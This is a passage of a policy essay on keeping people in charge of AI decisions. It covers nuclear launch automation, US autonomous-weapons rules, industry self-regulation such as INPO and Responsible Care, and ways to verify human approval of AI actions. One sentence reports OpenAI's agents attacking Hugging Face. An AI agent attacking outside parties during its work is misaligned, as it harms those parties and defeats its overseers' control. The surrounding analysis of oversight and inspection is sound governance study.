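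Militaries could provide better evidence by publishing how many of a system's proposed targets their officers reject, and why. A very low rejection rate might mean that the system is accurate or that the officers aren't checking, so investigators would also need to plant known errors among the proposals and see how many the officers caught.

### Nuclear launch

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure a response even if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that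 would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers had considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. Perimeter therefore delegated the decision to other people and used machines to determine when they received it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made accidental war less likely because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching at once. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack as one of Schelling's commitments would.

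On 16 November 2024, President Biden of the United States and President Xi of China met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a single sentence that did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Russia has made no equivalent pledge.

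The United States and China probably gave up very little, because secure forces reduce the value of speed. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a machine launch its missiles. Automation is worthwhile only if

*a* × *v* > *f* × *L*

where *a* is the yearly chance of a real surprise attack, *v* is what automation would save in such an attack, *f* is the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake, and *L* is the loss from the war it would start. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate days after losing everything on land. An automatic launch would save some land-based missiles but none of the cities already under attack, so *v* might be only 1% of *L*. A real attack would then have to be 100 times as likely as a mistaken launch. If a government had no forces that could survive an attack and put *v* at half of *L*, a real attack would need to be only twice as likely.

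A mistaken launch would also invite retaliation against the country whose machine made it, so that country couldn't count on others bearing all the loss. Warning systems can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm, though he had no proof at the time.

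North Korea fits this explanation. It has no comparable submarine force, and in 2022 it passed a law under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may refer to officers acting on advance orders rather than to a machine, but either way it takes the decision from the leader. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffert argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president too little time, and proposed an automated response. Their case depends on whether an attack could disable the submarines' chain of command as well as the land-based missiles. Technology that made submarines easy to find would strengthen it considerably.

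In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that nuclear launch requires positive human action. But when the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command in late 2025, the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. A state that opposes such a resolution may still keep people in charge of its own missiles while refusing to let other states define human control.

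In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum also orders a replacement policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore the ban, and the policy set by Congress still stands. But outsiders can no longer cite the framework's public ban as current policy.

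### What American policy requires

For conventional weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, though some news reports have claimed it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons and situations, and the directive does not require manual control. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

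Much of the human approval under the directive happens long before any attack. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The weapon must work as intended against an enemy who adapts, and must stop or get input from an operator if it can't stay within its limits of time and place. If its software learns and changes, testers must examine it again. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and such a need is most likely to arise when speed matters most.

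The department writes this directive for itself, so it is easier to loosen than a contract or a treaty. The department must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, and of any waiver, but it doesn't need Congress's consent. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" dropped the requirement for human judgment. The directive itself still contained that requirement in March.

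Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that attacks without approval can satisfy that definition if someone is monitoring it.

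Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of any revision to its autonomous weapons policy that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he was mainly concerned that hastily fielded weapons might kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host American bases, and that those countries could then withdraw permission for the bases. He was also concerned that an enemy might trick a weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego based his case for caution on military self-interest, which may persuade a defence department more readily than appeals to ethics.

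Congress may turn part of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. But Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. One expert, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

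The Pentagon is building an organisation around autonomy. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command doesn't by itself change who approves a strike, but it will have its own budget and staff, and its standing will depend on how much the rest of the military uses autonomous weapons.

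### The talks in Geneva and A Coruña

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

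The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement to hold talks leaves open whether any future rules would be legally binding. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

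The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 28%. Some observers and former officers therefore want to negotiate outside the convention. Willing states could then agree on strong rules, but the rules would not cover the states that refused to join, which include some of the largest makers of autonomous weapons.

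A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces non-binding documents that any government can endorse. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, compared support for the three documents produced so far. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives the latest count of endorsements for the most recent one.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
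|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among the 45 endorsers. Ukraine also endorsed the document, though it has more reason than almost any other country to delegate quickly. Its endorsement may reflect how little the document requires. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign, so the fall in support doesn't only reflect their views on military AI. The report also described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma" over whether to restrict themselves.

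### Is there an arms race?

According to the arms-race argument, no military can safely keep requiring human approval if its enemies drop it. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer set out a version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). A force that waits for people to decide may lose to one that doesn't, so each side delegates decisions to machines for fear that the other will. Two automated forces facing each other at close range could then begin fighting before anyone intended them to.

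American policy contains the same reasoning. Officials have long said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is conditional restraint, as in an assurance game, and its weak point is that it depends on judging correctly what competitors are doing. In the June memorandum, the White House treats that judgement as settled. It accuses rivals, without offering evidence, of deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage in AI. A rival that read this would have grounds to accuse the United States of the same thing.

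Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right description. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he pointed out that military spending on AI was too small a share of defence budgets, and was growing too slowly, to resemble past naval or nuclear races. He was worried instead that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field systems before testing them properly. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 revision of the directive, has argued that commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't trust or control.

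Scharre's point about budgets has weakened. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, more than 1% of its budget, and has since planned a command dedicated to them. Budgets are also a poor measure of delegation, because allowing existing drones to choose their own targets costs almost nothing. Two armies could therefore keep giving machines more authority without spending enough to count as racing.

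The Patriot review and the Soviet decision to keep officers in Perimeter's bunker support Horowitz's argument. In both cases a mistake would have killed the military's own people, and outsiders learned of the decision only later, so neither military was holding back to satisfy a rival. An army choosing targets in enemy territory has less to lose from its own errors, and human approval appears to have weakened most in targeting.

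Scharre has also compared automated forces to trading programs, which can react to one another faster than people can follow. He calls the military equivalent a "flash war". After sudden crashes, stock exchanges introduced rules that automatically halt all trading when prices fall too far. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that could halt them both, so each would have to stop its own machines while the other's might still be firing.

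## What made self-regulation hold or fail in other industries?

AI companies, like armies, have no shared authority that can stop them all. People in some other dangerous fields have agreed on limits anyway, some with a government that could step in and some without one. Those limits didn't concern AI's authority, but they are useful comparisons because each participant could have gained by breaking them, and some participants kept to them much better than others.

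In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that shared a fishery, forest or irrigation system and asked why some had looked after it for generations while others ruined it. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was, so enforcing the rule took almost no extra effort.

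Ostrom found eight design principles behind the arrangements that lasted. Four of them matter most here:

- **Clear boundaries:** everyone knows who must follow the rules and what the rules cover.
- **Monitoring:** the users, or people who answer to them, check what each user does.
- **Graduated sanctions:** a first breach brings a mild penalty and repeated breaches bring harsher ones.
- **Outside recognition:** the government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.

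Competing companies often share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research on American car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company issuing the recall. A shared reputation gives a firm a selfish reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made every member adopt it.

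The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes told members what to do but not how much pollution they could release. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the industry's trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, nobody outside had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

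Such a programme invites the problem Olson saw in large groups, *free riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Suppose a cleaner process costs a company $1 million and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $16 million, spread evenly over 160 companies. The company gets back only $100,000, so it does better to let other companies adopt the process.

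The programme is also prone to *adverse selection*, in which a group attracts the members it least wants because outsiders can't tell them apart from the rest. Membership makes a dirty company look respectable but does little for a clean one, because dirty companies can join too.

King and Lenox tested for both problems using official emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and product type, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Companies that were dirtier than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had more reputation to protect.

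Members didn't clean up faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, and in another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the programme hadn't caused it. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

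Comparing companies that join a self-regulation programme with those that don't is difficult because the two groups may differ in ways nobody recorded. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using the fact that a company enrols all its plants at once. In an example from their earlier working paper, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana. Any change at the Louisiana plant then reflects membership rather than the pressure in New Jersey.

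They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel nearly four years of the average decline. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average effect in most of its tests and increases of 7–9% in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

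For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Their estimate using a second method was only 0.66, but even that would save $180 million a year. The results for accidents and emissions probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions harm neighbours who may never find out. If so, Responsible Care worked where members already had their own reason to be careful.

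The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that accidents at one firm hurt other chemical firms more after Bhopal and less after Responsible Care began. The industry got much of the protection it wanted even though its members didn't pollute less than other companies, so it had little reason to demand more of them. It did eventually tighten the programme by making independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

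### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that each company with a nuclear licence was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all. Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this idea.

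Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, many on loan from the companies, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. A full review brings 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other plants. They watch the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies.

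INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and gives the results to the company's chief executive in person. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives also have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly rated plants explain themselves to the others. The chairman of one utility, which ran dozens of other power plants, said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear station but knew less about his coal-fired units.

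A bad score also costs a company money, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the companies own together, and the scores affect what members pay. A separate federal law can require owners to contribute more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage from a major accident at any plant, so each company has a financial stake in the safety of the others.

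If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive, then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. If INPO discovers a breach of the law, it also has to make sure that the breach is reported to the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

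The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of how much INPO could do without the threat of NRC action. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the worst score. INPO returned to the plant, wrote to the company's leaders and met them repeatedly, and in late 1986 it improved the score to a 4.

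On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. People interviewed by the company later described video games, rubber-band fights and at least one time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to let INPO read those interviews.

INPO had identified bad management 27 months before the shutdown, but its warnings, scores and embarrassing meetings didn't change the company enough. The shutdown cost the owner about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO's criticism carried more weight after that. The campaign group TMIA (2019) reports that Austin resigned in February 1988, after Pate's report became public.

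### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

INPO's leaders told a presidential commission in 2010 that the typical American reactor had gone from producing about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to 91%, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) adds that workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

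These figures compare the same industry before and after INPO, and because every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a company can raise it by shutting down less often for maintenance.

The timing doesn't suggest a quick effect. According to US government figures, the average reactor ran at 56% of capacity in 1980 and 58% in 1985, and didn't reach 88% until 2000. In the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which let owners keep more of the profit from running a reactor well. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that this change, and the sale of plants to larger specialist companies, raised output by about 10%.

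INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement. It spread lessons from one plant's failures to all the others, and at Peach Bottom it understood what was wrong. In its first 15 years it also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they fixed a safety problem. Nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused, especially since it keeps the plant scores secret.

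In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explains why other industries find INPO's model hard to copy. He notes that nuclear utilities serve different regions and compete little, use nearly identical technology, and have few trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. A single accident also frightened them all at once.

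INPO's position also depends on the NRC, whose support may be weakening. Participants in a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University warned that events over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026).

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did.

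About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976. The moratorium resembles pacing, while the later rules are closer to limits on authority because they governed how people used an ability they already had.

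Scientists had several reasons to comply with the moratorium. It lasted only seven months, and few laboratories had the skills to break it. Most depended on a handful of public funders, and almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. Scientists who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment had to publish it, which would reveal the violation, so defecting in secret would have brought very little reward.

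Compliance became harder once a valuable discovery was within reach. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, and used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The breach became public within months, which suggests that monitoring worked fairly well even then. NIH could also punish violations, and in 1981 it withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who had given recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without approval.

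NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. No accident had occurred, and when researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, they found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Commercial interest and fear of foreign competition added to the pressure for change, but NIH made the changes in public, after debate and with evidence that critics could examine. This is very different from an approval rule that weakens because the person approving requests has stopped reading them.

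The NIH rules did not bind private companies, although most said they followed them. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, and that this was no longer true with so many working for companies.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists now order custom DNA from companies. A malicious buyer could order parts of a dangerous virus, so in 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the customer and the requested sequence. The consortium has said its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity.

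The other 20% matters more than its size suggests, because a malicious buyer needs only one careless seller. Consortium membership doesn't guarantee careful screening either. In an FBI-approved test that MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies, including consortium members, shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

Screening DNA orders puts careful companies at a disadvantage, which has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Suppose checking an order costs $4 on average, mostly for experts to examine suspicious matches. When DNA cost $1 a letter, that added 0.4% to the price of a 1,000-letter gene. At 8 cents a letter, it adds 5%. The customer may also wait longer, and a legitimate customer gets nothing in return, since the DNA is the same either way.

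Some of the companies that screen have therefore asked governments to require every company to screen. The Biden administration instead told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. This put companies that didn't screen at a disadvantage, because they would lose those customers. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and by the end of 2025 no replacement had appeared.

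Britain published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require companies selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. Such a law would cover foreign sellers as well as European ones, but not buyers who make DNA on their own laboratory machines, unless the machines do their own screening.

### What the four cases have in common

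The table compares the cases by Ostrom's four principles.

| | Boundaries | Monitoring | Sanctions | Role of government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Members of one trade association | Members graded themselves | Offers of help; no expulsions | Antitrust law limited penalties | No reduction in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | Visits by experts from other plants | Warnings, higher insurance costs, suspension | A regulator could close plants | Large gains, partly INPO's doing |
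| Recombinant DNA | Publicly funded laboratories | Publication, colleagues and local committees | Loss of grants | Funders adopted the rules | Moratorium held; few known breaches of the rules |
| Gene synthesis | Consortium members, with rivals outside | Each company checks its own orders | Few | Guidance and an interrupted purchasing rule | Wide coverage with serious gaps |

The fishers Ostrom studied could often enforce their rules without outside help, but companies that share a reputation seem to need it. Fishers go hungry if they exhaust the fishery, whereas a chemical company can protect its reputation with good publicity. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by being lenient. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,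 that effective programmes also have a forum where members can revise the rules.

Unlike the chemical and gene synthesis companies, INPO and the DNA scientists had a powerful government body behind them. They also faced weaker competition. Either difference could explain why they did better, and four cases are too few to tell which.

### Which of these conditions do AI companies meet?

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, fewer than belong to INPO. Their leaders know one another and can notice when one of them is absent. By Olson's reasoning, such a small group should find it easier to cooperate than 160 chemical companies did.

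But that is only true of decisions the developers make themselves, such as whether AI may run their research. Thousands of banks, hospitals and armies decide how much authority to give the AI they buy. For those decisions, developers are more like DNA companies. They can refuse certain uses, but the customer can look for another supplier that allows them. An AI model whose developer has published its weights is like a DNA machine in the customer's own laboratory, because nobody else sees what the customer does with it.

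AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people called for a ban on the whole industry. Yet customers can tell AI companies apart better than most people could distinguish chemical companies in the 1980s. Many switched from ChatGPT to Claude when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A company that expects to gain customers from a rival's disgrace has less reason to prevent it.

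The AI companies also have no jointly owned insurer that raises a member's premiums when its controls are poor. Suppose five companies agreed to split the bill for any accident equally. An accident that did $1 billion of damage would cost each of them $200 million, so all five would want to inspect one another. But the company at fault would pay only a fifth of the bill, which would tempt it to take more risks. The nuclear companies' insurer counters that temptation by charging more for badly run plants, which it can do only because INPO's inspectors tell it which plants are badly run.

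AI companies would struggle to inspect each other the way nuclear plants do. An engineer from one nuclear plant learns little of commercial value by visiting another, but an OpenAI researcher reading Anthropic's logs would learn how to catch up. The two companies did test each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to customers, and those tests could not show who approves decisions inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR avoid this conflict of interest, but they have no insurer or regulator to act on a bad report.

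Leading is also worth far more in AI than in nuclear power. A laboratory that let AI run its research might gain a permanent lead, whereas a utility does not take over the country's electricity supply by running its reactor carelessly. American utilities don't compete with Chinese ones, but a Chinese AI company can offer its models to almost anyone, so an American agreement would leave out important competitors.

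The consumers' antitrust suit shows that AI companies can't yet count on the government to recognize their right to make joint rules. Their pledges so far look more like early Responsible Care than INPO, because companies largely report on themselves and face no penalty for falling short. Government spending could give them a financial reason for restraint, as NIH grants did for biologists and the purchasing rule briefly did for DNA companies. The Pentagon used its spending against restraint when it dropped Anthropic.

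## Which agreed limits on AI authority could be checked and enforced?

An INPO inspector can watch operators work in a nuclear control room, but an inspector in a data centre would see racks of chips and could not tell whether a person had approved what the software was doing. Companies or states that agreed to reserve some decisions for people would need other ways to check on one another, as well as a reason to stay in the agreement.

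### Why authority is harder to inspect than computing power

Training a very capable model leaves large physical traces. Suppose a developer uses 10^27 arithmetic operations to train one model. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training. Training on 100,000 of these chips would take about 290 days and draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites can photograph the site, the power company knows who is buying the electricity, and only a few factories can make the chips.

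An AI's authority depends on software permissions and working habits. A supplier that requires a clerk to approve its AI's payments above $50,000 could raise the threshold to $5 million in under a minute, then lower it again before an inspector arrived. Its hardware and electricity use would stay the same, so monitoring them would not reveal the change. The supplier could also defect without changing the threshold if the clerk approved payments without reading them.

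The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and they see much that is unrelated to the agreement. AI meets both conditions, since the same model can sort job applicants for one customer and military targets for another.

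### Inspection can reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Vaynman argued that an agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but that inspection can also show a rival where and how to attack. If catching a cheat takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it. They found evidence of this trade-off in the years between the world wars, during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections to gather information about Saddam Hussein's security forces.

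Human approval is especially hard to inspect because the evidence could reveal to an enemy how much it slows an army down. To prove that an officer approves every strike, an army would have to show inspectors what she saw, how long she took and what she rejected. An enemy that learned approval usually takes 90 seconds would know how quickly it had to move its missile launchers. An army that reviews targets carefully therefore has more reason to keep these records secret than one that barely reviews them.

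Suppose an army breaks the rule in one strike out of 20. An inspector who sees 20 randomly chosen records has a 64% chance of finding at least one breach, and needs 59 records to raise the chance to 95%. If the generals will release only 20 recent records, the parties to the agreement have to accept a better than one-in-three chance that the inspector will miss the breaches. The army might safely release more records after six months, but then the inspector would detect breaches six months later.

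This problem is easier for competing companies. They can let an outsider read their records and report only whether each has complied, and a court can punish the outsider for leaking anything else. Hostile armies have no court that both would trust to do this.

### Evidence of who really decides

An *action log* records what a system did, when, and with whose permission. A company can make its log hard to falsify by giving an outsider a short code calculated from each day's entries. If anyone edits the entries later, the code no longer matches. But the log won't include actions by systems the company never connected to it, and it can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" read what they were approving.

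Staffing figures help reveal careless approval. If a company logs 10,000 approvals a day and has five reviewers on its payroll working eight-hour shifts, the reviewers spend an average of at most 14 seconds on each approval. Many businesses could safely disclose both numbers. Approval rates are less informative. If an AI makes one mistake in 10,000 proposals, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of them, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. An inspector would have to watch about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing the perfect reviewer reject one.

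Planting mistakes is a much faster test. Suppose a careful reviewer catches nine in ten planted mistakes and an inattentive one catches one in ten. An inspector who plants five, and passes anyone who catches at least three, will misjudge either kind of reviewer less than 1% of the time. The inspector also doesn't need to read the company's real payments. But the test fails if the company can recognise the planted cases. It also wouldn't work for military targeting, because no army would let a rival insert false entries into its target list.

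*Embedded evaluators*, such as METR's at Anthropic, are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could run such tests, and they can ask engineers why a permission was changed, which logs are unlikely to record. In his November essay, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a new law, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about much else but supports requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

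An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Without common standards, evaluation results are hard to compare. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) noted that companies assess the same risk with different methods, and that their willingness to keep voluntary promises may change with their business incentives.

Governments are starting to press companies to accept outside checks. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California need not publish its criteria for accrediting AI auditors until May 2027, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), and its mandatory register of auditors doesn't start until 2029. Developers may therefore choose their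 auditors before California has decided who is qualified.

Chips that report their own use, as Aarne and Petrie propose, could show how heavily a developer was using its hardware and perhaps which model was running. They couldn't show whether the model was doing safety research or making its successor more capable, or whether a person had approved the work.

Employees often know things that neither chips nor logs record, such as that nobody has opened an invoice since March. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers inside AI labs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found such protections in most of the advanced AI frameworks it examined; the exceptions were New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary Seoul commitments. But delegating work to AI removes potential whistleblowers. If each of 20 clerks has an independent 10% chance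 of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. With only two clerks left, it is 19%.

### Laws on oversight and self-improvement

Evidence of a breach achieves little unless it leads to consequences. Three tests help judge a proposed limit: whether others would see a breach in time to respond, whether each party is better off inside the agreement than outside it, and what a defector would lose.

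The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. For most systems, the Act doesn't require anyone to approve a decision in advance. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

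These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Regulators will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion saves €2 million a year by neglecting oversight. Even the maximum fine of €30 million would deter it only if regulators had at least a 7% chance of catching it each year. The Act doesn't cover military uses.

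Amodei's proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. A legal wait would have an advantage over Anthropic's 14-day experiment because no American developer would fall behind another by complying. Embedded evaluators could check when training ended and when the model began other work.

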